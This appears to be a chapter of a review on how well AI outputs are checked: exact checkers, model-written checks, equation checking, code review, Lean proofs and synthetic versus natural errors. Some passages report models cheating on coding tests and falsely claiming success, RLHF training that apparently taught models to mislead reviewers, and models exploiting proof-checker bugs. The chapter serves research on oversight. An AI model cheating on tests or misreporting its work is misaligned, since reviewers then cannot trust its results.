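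In the main experiment, GPT-4 proposed a solution, and either GPT-4 or the exact program accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, GPT-4 was given all its earlier attempts with the feedback on them and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The program either reported only that the answer was wrong or described the errors. In a simpler version, GPT-4 was given only the original prompt each time, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

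The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, same prompt up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
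| Exact checker, same prompt up to 25 times | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four sets, while the exact checker raised it on all of them. Taking the most common of 15 answers made almost no difference, so the extra attempts helped only because the checker could identify a correct one.

Repeating the same prompt up to 15 times achieved about 60% or more of the largest gain from feedback on every set. It also uses fewer tokens, since the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, but Blocksworld is an exception. There, the model solved 87% of problems when told its first error, compared with 60% when told only that its answer was wrong and 72% with 25 fresh attempts.

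GPT-4's verdicts explain much of the damage from self-critique. In the terms used for other detectors, with wrong solutions as the positive class, they were:

| Problems | Recall | False alarm rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% | 20.7% | 69 points |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% | 95.8% | −2 points |
| Blocksworld | 81.4% | 15.5% | 66 points |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 points |

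On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution, so the loop discarded correct solutions and ended on later, worse ones. GPT-4's written critiques were also unreliable, and on graph colouring they often cited edges that did not exist.

The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. If every attempt had a 5% chance of being right, about 29% of the answers accepted by a checker with these error rates would be right, yet self-critique solved only 3% of the problems. The number of verdicts suggests that the error rates come partly from solutions prepared for the test, and GPT-4 may have been worse at judging its natural mistakes. Its attempts may also have got worse as the list of earlier failures grew.

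Current reasoning models check solutions much better than this version of GPT-4 did, so the losses from self-critique are probably smaller now. The exact checker's advantage does not depend on the model, because the checker never accepts a wrong solution, however convincing.

### Checks that a model writes for the task

Most tasks have no ready-made checker. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, have a model write one from examples:

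1. The model reads a description of the task and a set of outputs labelled right or wrong. It writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which tests one property of an output.
2. A program runs each set on the labelled outputs and counts the errors it misses and the false alarms it raises.
3. The model looks at examples of both and proposes changes, such as a new function or a stricter version of an old one.
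4. After 20 rounds of changes, the program keeps the set with the best score.

The final sets contain only one to six functions. The labelled outputs, which contain natural mistakes, were GPT-4.1's answers to competition mathematics (AIME), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), tasks that require calling other software (ComplexFuncBench) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFBench).

The scores are consistent with an average of two F1 scores, one with wrong answers as the positive class and one with correct answers as the positive class. On such an average, a checker that gives every answer the same verdict scores x / (1 + x), where x is the share of answers for which that verdict is right. The second column of the table gives this score as a baseline, calculated from GPT-4.1's accuracy using whichever verdict scores higher. The other columns give the scores before and after the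 search for two of the five models that wrote checks.

| Benchmark | Same verdict for everything | GPT-5.4's checks | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 38.8 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 46.7 → 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.9 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 38.6 → 64.0 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 38.2 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 55.6 → 96.4 |
| IFBench | 39.5 | 28.5 → 42.6 | 29.4 → 81.5 |

The largest improvement, 55 points, is real progress because the resulting score of 85.1 is far above the baseline. Some of the smaller improvements may not be progress. The score of GPT-5.4 mini's checks for IFBench rose from 25.7, the score for accepting every answer, to 39.5, the score for rejecting every answer, and neither strategy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

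The search and the scoring also used the same labelled answers, so the scores would probably be lower on new data. For a harder test, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the finished checks to another model's answers to the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks held up on IFBench, at 79.5, but dropped from 96.4 to 74.3 on ComplexFuncBench. GPT-5.4's checks dropped from 85.1 to 49.7 on ComplexFuncBench. A checker that rejected every answer would get the same score if nearly all the answers were wrong.

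These scores don't show how many false alarms the checks raise. The search gives a bonus to any set of checks that passes more than half of the correct answers and flags more than half of the wrong ones, so a set could earn the bonus with a false alarm rate just under 50%.

The checks also depend partly on a model's judgement. Before the functions run, a model extracts the values they need from the answer, such as its equations or final result. The most common functions test format or structure, which may predict whether an answer is right but does not prove it.

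The checks still helped GPT-4.1 when it could run them on a draft. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, where a failed check often shows directly what needs changing. The gains were smaller on AIME (36.7% to 43.3%), LiveCodeBench (39.0% to 42.9%) and ComplexFuncBench (61.7% to 63.3%).

### Checking equations while the model reasons

An outside check can also run before the answer is finished. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, published in November, check equations as a model writes them:

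1. A program scans the model's working for completed equations. It skips definitions and equations that look like conditions to solve.
2. An algebra program puts numbers in place of the symbols and compares the two sides. This takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing in the meantime.
3. If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step. It then adds a sentence starting with "Wait", which says that the line is wrong and gives the two unequal values.
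4. The model continues from there and has to find the correction itself.

The test used 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 points are modest, but the models wrote only 6–7% more tokens. The corrections seem to be responsible for the gains, because accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a failed check and hardly changed among the others.

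Depending on the model, the checks flagged 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without intervention. They also flagged many correct answers. Elimelech and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate, but their figures imply a minimum for Qwen3 30B. Without intervention, 37.6% of its answers were wrong, and the checks flagged at most 72% of those, or 27% of all answers. Since the checks flagged at least 53% of all answers, at least 26% of all answers were correct but flagged, which is about two-fifths of the correct answers.

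Some of these were not mistakes by the checker, because a model can write a false equation and recover from it later, but others probably were. The checker looks at each equation in isolation, so it can reject one that is true only under the problem's assumptions. For example, √(x² + 2x + 1) = x + 1 holds when x is a length, but fails if the checker tries x = −2. After a false alarm, the model only has to redo one step.

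An equation checker catches some errors much better than others. In the school mathematics problem about Gerald's chores, the synthetic error "32 / 8 = 50" would fail the check. The small models' natural mistake, an answer of 40 chores, came from a correct division, so it would pass. A test set made by replacing numbers would greatly overstate how well an equation checker finds natural mistakes.

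Whole programs can pass a check for the same reason. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a written planning problem into code for an optimisation program. One problem was to send as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. GPT-4o mini left out the rule that the water entering each intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, which the problem's text never states. The code still runs and reports an optimum, but that solution may have more water flowing out of a reservoir than into it.

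Earlier systems mostly corrected code only when it crashed, so they could not detect this error. Liu and colleagues have one model describe the constraints in the finished code and another compare that description with the constraints expected for that type of problem. In two more calls, a model interprets the solution and judges whether it makes sense. Their system averaged 64.3% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a standard prompt and 50.6% for OptiMUS, an earlier system. Some of the gain comes from identifying the type of problem before writing any code. The new checks again rely on a model's opinion.

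### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, the best-documented case from everyday use. The tool reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as OpenAI's own.

Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change that looks fine can still break code elsewhere that depends on it. OpenAI let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code. On recent changes to popular open-source projects, human evaluators found that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Additional training for code review improved it further. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together,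 so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The author changes the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The share of comments that authors act on is a rough measure of precision. It can overstate precision if authors make trivial changes to satisfy the reviewer, or understate it if they ignore a real bug. The 7-point difference could mean the reviewer is less accurate on the agent's code, or people treat that code differently.

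Counting the comments that authors act on can't measure recall, because the count leaves out bugs that the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer leaves one comment on each of 360 out of 1,000 pull requests by the agent, and authors respond to 166 of those comments by fixing a real bug. Recall would be 83% if 200 of the 1,000 pull requests contained a bug, but 28% if 600 did. In both cases, OpenAI would see comments on 36% of pull requests and fixes for 46% of comments.

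To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's code. It found a large share of the serious ones, even when it used far fewer tokens than the agent had used to write the code. But it consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and the difference grew when the reviewer had less computation. The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, which may miss the kinds of mistake it makes. The agent's bugs could also be harder to find.

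The known bugs came from comments that an earlier model had made and people had confirmed. The set excludes bugs that model missed, so recall on all bugs is probably lower. OpenAI concludes from the comment figures that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on human code, but the test of known bugs suggests that it is somewhat less effective on Codex's code.

### When a comment is worth making

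A reviewer that reports every suspicion wastes people's time, and they may stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept somewhat lower recall for fewer false alarms. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The author has to pay the cost of checking whether or not the comment is right. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the time saved if it is, V the time needed to check it, and F the extra time lost if it is wrong. Commenting is worthwhile when

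p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

which rearranges to

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose catching a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment then saves time on average only if confidence in it is above 15/70, or about 21%. At 30% confidence, it saves an average of 18 − 5 − 7 = 6 minutes. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes of later work, the threshold is 15/20, or 75%, and a comment at 30% confidence loses an average of 9 minutes. If catching the bug saves 5 minutes or less, commenting doesn't save time at any level of confidence.

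The same calculation applies to a detector's precision. When 5% of outputs are wrong, the example detector with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has a precision of 24%. Each flag would save just under two minutes on average if every real error wasted an hour, but would lose about ten minutes if every error wasted only ten minutes. So a detector that most people would call inaccurate can still be worth using when errors are serious.

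The rule works only if the reviewer's confidence is accurate. If the reviewer reports 80% confidence in comments that are right half the time, its comments on 10-minute bugs would pass the 75% threshold but lose 5 minutes each on average. Checking the thresholds therefore requires labelled comments, grouped by the confidence the reviewer gave them.

The time spent checking flags and the harm from false alarms also explain why OpenAI uses different verifiers for training and for reviewing people's code. During training, no one reads the flags. If checking therefore takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, the verifier should flag a 60-minute bug when its probability is above 1/61, or less than 2%. A verifier with a threshold that low would annoy people with false alarms if it reviewed their code.

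When a reviewer with a high reporting threshold leaves no comment, it may have found nothing, or it may have found a possible error that fell below the threshold. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of correctness.

### Formal proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal proof checking is the strictest of these methods. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a precise computer language, and a program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. In Lean, the most widely used language for this in recent AI work, a small program called the kernel does the final check. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that only the kernel has to be trusted, and the proof can come from anywhere. A proof by an unreliable model is therefore as trustworthy as one by a mathematician if the kernel accepts both.

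OpenAI provided a large test of this approach on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

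Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

The withdrawals illustrate what formal checking prevents. A sign error makes a step fail, so the kernel would have rejected a complete formal proof that contained it. The case for formal proof rests on how the kernel works, and the withdrawals add only weak statistical evidence. All three come from one error, and since 55% of the papers had no Lean code, a randomly placed error would land in that group more often than not.

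### What a proof checker cannot catch

The kernel can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the paper's author intended. Xena, a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

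Someone would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. A formal statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that a equals b, the theorem would be reduced to the claim that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ. That is much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof without warning that most of Fermat's theorem was missing.

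Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the paper's main result.

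Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. Leech and colleagues point out that the statement of one major result in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, so it leaves little room for a mistake. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, relies on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups (exceptional cases in the classification), and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

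In October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that the checks were still incomplete for many of the papers, but that there was no reason to expect them to fail. The remaining checks need people who know both the mathematics and Lean, but they take much less work than reading the proofs, because a reader can ignore a proof once the kernel has accepted it.

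Checking a formal proof can also take a lot of memory. Xena reports running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. Xena declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine that Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is itself a program and can contain bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. The developers received a report three days later and pushed a fix within an hour, by their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug let a malicious program get any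 theorem accepted, including a false one.

Running a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution. Nanoda, one such checker, did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely miss the same honest mistake, but they offer less protection against a proof designed to exploit both, whether by a person or by a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted.

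## Why gains on natural mistakes are often small

A proof checker rejects a false step whether someone planted it or a model wrote it by mistake. Detectors that learn from examples or rely on a model's judgement often find the planted step much more easily. There are at least five possible reasons:

1. The detector learned to recognise traces of the insertion.
2. The detector lacks the same knowledge as the generator.
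3. The generator already found and removed its easier mistakes.
4. Checking the task is as hard as doing it.
5. The detector is better than its score, because the test hides the gain.

Several of these can be true of the same detector, but they call for different remedies. For example, more realistic insertions would help a detector that had learned traces of insertion, but would not supply missing knowledge.

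### Traces of the insertion

An inserted error can differ from the surrounding text in style, length or position. A detector trained on such errors may learn to spot these differences without learning to check the content. It would then do well on errors inserted in the same way, worse on errors inserted by another method, and badly on natural mistakes. This explanation applies only to detectors trained on inserted errors, so it doesn't account for GPT-4's low recall on ReaLMistake, where GPT-4 was only prompted.

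*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) trained a small code model to find places where a Python function uses the wrong variable. Half the training examples were correct functions, and the other half were copies with a randomly chosen wrong variable. The detector was almost perfect on new functions altered in the same way. When the inserted bugs in the test set were replaced with real ones that programmers had made and later fixed, recall fell by 56 points and precision by 7. Traces left by inserting the bugs could explain this, but so could the choice of variable. A random wrong variable may look more out of place than one that a programmer confused with the right one.

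The detectors in *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) clearly relied on a surface feature. *RXSynth* trained two small code models on synthetic pairs of Java methods, one buggy and one repaired, and then tested them on real pairs. The models picked the buggy version 70.4% and 74.8% of the time. A rule that always labelled the shorter version as buggy scored 84.7%, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 real pairs where the repair added no code, both trained models fell to about chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94%. The small models had apparently learned mostly that repairs make code longer, which doesn't help when there is no repaired version to compare.

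In the same study, trained detectors that were given only one version of a method had an AUROC between about 0.55 and 0.64 on real bugs, whether they had trained on synthetic or real bugs. This is evidence against synthetic training data as the cause of the low scores. Missing information is a likelier cause, since whether a method crashes can also depend on code elsewhere that calls it.

Some detectors trained only on inserted errors do find natural ones. CriticGPT did, and *HalluPeer* (2026) reports a similar result for false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on errors that a model had inserted. Its scores changed little when two other models inserted the test errors, so it had not simply learned one model's style. It found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but with so few errors, its true recall could be as low as 83%. Its false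 alarm rate was 22.1%, which means about 250 false alarms if the rate is per review.

He et al. addressed this problem by training the detector in two phases. For wrong variables, it learned first from 147,409 inserted bugs and an equal number of correct functions, then from 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions. Leaving out either phase, or mixing the two, gave worse results. Inserted errors can therefore be useful for initial training even when they are a poor substitute for natural ones.

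### Knowledge that the generator lacked

A model that has learned the wrong date for an event may give that date when asked and accept it when checking. If missing knowledge is the problem, a detector should miss many of the errors on questions it can't answer itself. More reasoning should help little, while a reference document or a better-informed model should help a lot. Self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, fit this pattern because the model also tends to approve them.

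However, recognising a fact can take less knowledge than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them repeatedly during training. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to judge answers also lasted longer than their ability to produce them.

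Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about real events between 2002 and 2024. When very little had been written about an event, the models could neither recall nor check the answer. With more coverage they could check it but not reliably recall it, and with plenty they could do both. The models did not reach this last stage for winning lottery numbers from any year, and they reached it earliest for stock index prices.

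For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score from memory half the time. When the researchers proposed scores for it to check, it rejected 88% of the wrong ones (its recall as an error detector) and 20% of the correct ones (its false alarm rate). Increasing the reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve memory of the facts or overall checking accuracy, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept any proposed answer, right or wrong.

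But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, so these were synthetic errors. GPT 5.4 might reject far fewer of the wrong scores it produces itself, because those are already plausible to it. Davidson and colleagues similarly point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

A more specific weakness is that a model may know the current answer and still fail to catch an outdated one. When the researchers changed an invented fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The frontier models had similar trouble with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in the previous or following week than to reject a random song from the top ten.

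A verifier's lack of skill also causes false alarms. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves while checking a solution to it. On hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

The remedy is to give the detector information that the generator didn't have, from a search, a reference solution, a tool or a better-informed model. A second model that lacks the same information tends to make the same errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a detector that read only the better model's activations was slightly more accurate at finding errors shared by two models than a detector that read both models' activations.

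### Errors that survive the model's own checks

A reasoning model usually rereads and corrects its work before it answers. Mistakes in the final answer are therefore usually ones it has already missed at least once, and a second check of the same kind is likely to miss many of them too.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its drafts. A check has a 90% chance of catching each of 80 errors and a 10% chance of catching each of the other 20. The model fixes the errors the check catches, then runs the same check on the rest.

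| Check | Easy errors present | Hard errors present | Errors caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 72 + 2 = 74 | 74% |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 7.2 + 1.8 = 9 | 35% |
| Third | 0.8 | 16.2 | 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3 | 14% |

The second check is as good as the first but catches only 9 of the remaining 26 errors, because 18 of those 26 are hard. If a researcher inserted the original mixture of 80 easy and 20 hard errors into finished answers, the same check would catch 74% of them. The check would look twice as good on inserted errors as on natural ones, even if the insertions left no traces.

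This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent within each group, so the second check still has a 90% chance of catching an easy error that the first missed. If the model misreads the same sentence in the same way in both checks, the second will catch fewer than nine errors, possibly none. The calculation also assumes that repairs never introduce new mistakes.

A different kind of detector may add more, even if it is worse overall. One that catches 60% of both groups would find only 60 of the original 100 errors, compared with 74 for the first check. But it would find about 16 of the 26 errors that the first check missed, compared with nine for a second check like the first.

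If this explanation is right, stronger generators should leave errors that are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when 15 models checked one another's solutions. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. The comparison used problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors didn't simply come from harder problems. Recall also had no consistent relationship with problem difficulty.

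Surface errors, such as self-contradictions, became less common as the generators improved. Strong models more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. This doesn't show that they had corrected their easier mistakes, because Zhou and colleagues used the settings for Qwen3's non-thinking mode, and a strong model may make few obvious errors in the first place. Models that seldom correct errors in their own text (the authorship blind spot) wouldn't remove many easy mistakes either. The survival argument, that models remove their easy mistakes before giving a final answer, should apply best to reasoning models. Testing it directly would require both their drafts and their final answers.

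### Training that rewards approval

Training on reviewers' ratings could remove easy mistakes in a similar way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, make this argument about AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. It has three steps:

1. Training on human feedback makes outputs more likely if reviewers approve of them.
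2. On tasks without clear criteria for success, reviewers consistently miss certain kinds of error.
3. Training discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated among the latter.

Further training could make the remaining errors harder still to spot. Bowkis and colleagues don't assume that the agents are trying to deceive anyone.

The paper argues for these claims but reports no experiment that tests them. It cites evidence that current models produce false proofs, oversell incomplete work and cheat on tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make serious errors on difficult work, but not that the errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors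 are currently fairly easy to catch.

They also argue that agents will make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents may also produce more work than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. These are also predictions, although the paper cites earlier research on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

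Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using rewards that come from people's ratings or an automatic imitation of them. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

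After RLHF, reviewers approved more of the outputs, but the models were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues also tested a type of probe that had achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The probe did no better than chance on the errors that remained after RLHF.

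Those results are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their own evidence is not comprehensive. The optimisation argument is plausible but has little reliable experimental support.

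Bowkis and colleagues propose tests on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts find difficult, because the experts' answers would show which errors the non-experts missed. A more specific test would compare the same model's mistakes before and after training for approval. If the argument is right, recall should fall most for reviewers similar to those who provided the feedback. A team can keep at least one detector out of training so that the model never learns what that detector misses.

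### Whether checking is easier than solving

Checking may be too difficult for a detector even when it has all the facts it needs. Checking a long calculation can mean repeating it, and a gap in a proof may be as hard to notice as it was to avoid. If this is the main problem, the detector should have low recall on problems it can't solve, for both inserted and natural errors. More reasoning should help, and gains should be large on tasks where answers are quick to check.

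The generation-verification gap is how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A factual gap exists when recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. A computational gap exists when a solution takes a long search to find but little work to check. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can recognise better writing than it can produce.

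Some papers use the term differently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, then subtract the share on which the method selects a correct answer. This gap was 4.2 points for Weaver (91.9% − 87.7%) and 19.7 points for a majority vote. A large gap on this definition means the method often fails to select a correct answer when the samples contain one, whereas on the usual definition it means checking is relatively easy.

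Raw percentages can also exaggerate the gap between recalling answers and judging them. GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the basketball scores and averaged 84% when judging proposed ones, but a random yes or no is right half the time, while a random score is almost never right. Informedness, which corrects for guessing, was 68 points on the judging task.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, verifiers' accuracy on problems of medium difficulty rose almost in proportion to how well they solved problems themselves. On hard mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, averaged over correct and wrong solutions, an informedness of 30 points. GPT-4o was the only closed model they tested, so today's models would probably do better on the same problems.

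Pandit and colleagues found a similar relationship on olympiad proofs, where the ranking of the detectors roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 at locating errors on ProcessBench scored only 37.3 on these proofs. The three models that wrote the proofs were still better at judging their own steps than at getting them right. Checking therefore seems easier for them than solving, although it requires much of the same ability.

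An exact checker helps only if someone can write down what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that models can easily apply a specification, but that writing one is another generation task, with its own omissions. The study found that model-written tests rejected too many correct alternatives. Building a checker may therefore be harder for models than checking an answer.

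### An experiment with multiplication and Sudoku

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025) tests whether results on natural mistakes are poor because checking is difficult. The researchers used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

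They trained two versions of each model for each task. One version learned only from correct worked solutions. The other learned from a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. Each wrong step was followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the model on that phrase and the correct step but not on the wrong step, so it wouldn't learn to make the error.

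In the multiplication comparison described earlier, the inserted errors closely resembled real ones. They included exact copies of 95.3% of Qwen's mistakes, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the insertion program had a more than 15% chance of producing Qwen's exact mistake.

To measure recognition, the researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and let the error-trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected if the right step followed. The natural mistakes came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

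| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition fell sharply for every model and task except Qwen on multiplication. Overall accuracy on multiplication improved by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

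Checking a step in multiplication takes about as much work as doing it. Checking a move in these Sudoku puzzles is easier than finding one, because finding it means searching for a cell that can hold only one number, while checking it only requires looking at the numbers already placed. If the difficulty of checking were the main reason for the drop in recognition, the models should have recognised far more of their natural mistakes in Sudoku than in multiplication. But Qwen recognised only 8% in Sudoku, compared with 78% in multiplication. Two models did gain more accuracy on Sudoku, which suggests that easier checking helps somewhat, but it didn't prevent the drop in recognition.

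The researchers instead attribute the small gains to a mismatch in where errors occur. They inserted errors at random points, but a model makes mistakes where its own calculation goes wrong. The same wrong number can be easy to notice in one context and hard to notice in another. For example, a model may learn to flag steps that it wouldn't have written itself. This would catch most inserted errors but miss the model's natural mistakes, because those are steps it would write. The training set can contain every type of error and still have too few of them in the contexts where the model naturally makes mistakes.

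Alternatively, the models may have lacked the skill needed at those points, so they rechecked the step and got the same wrong result. Training on natural mistakes without adding any new information would help distinguish the two explanations. If recognition recovered, the main problem would be the mismatch. If it didn't, the model would probably need outside help.

Qwen's multiplication result shows that training on inserted errors can transfer to natural mistakes. Qwen, a specialised mathematics model, already got 92% of the multiplication problems right after training on correct solutions. Many of its remaining mistakes may have been slips in calculations it could usually do. But it corrected only 40% of its natural mistakes, even though it recognised 78% of them, compared with correcting 99% of inserted errors. In a quarter of the failed corrections, it repeated the wrong step. Even a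 useful detector could produce only a small gain here, because only 8% of answers were wrong and correcting 40% of them would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

The conclusion may not extend to larger models. CriticGPT and the peer-review detector were much larger, and both transferred from inserted errors to natural ones. A model with about a billion parameters has little general checking ability, and this one learned to recognise errors through one fixed phrase. Multiplication and Sudoku also have short, exact steps, unlike essays or large programs. The researchers measured the overlap between natural and inserted errors only for multiplication, so the inserted Sudoku errors may have been less realistic. They also suggest that the mismatch explains the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, but they didn't train a model that way for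 comparison.

### Gains that the measurement hides

Sometimes a detector finds many natural mistakes but the reported score doesn't show it, often because mistakes are rare in the test set. After He and colleagues put real bugs into their test set, they added many correct functions, because bugs are rare in practice, and precision fell to 3%.

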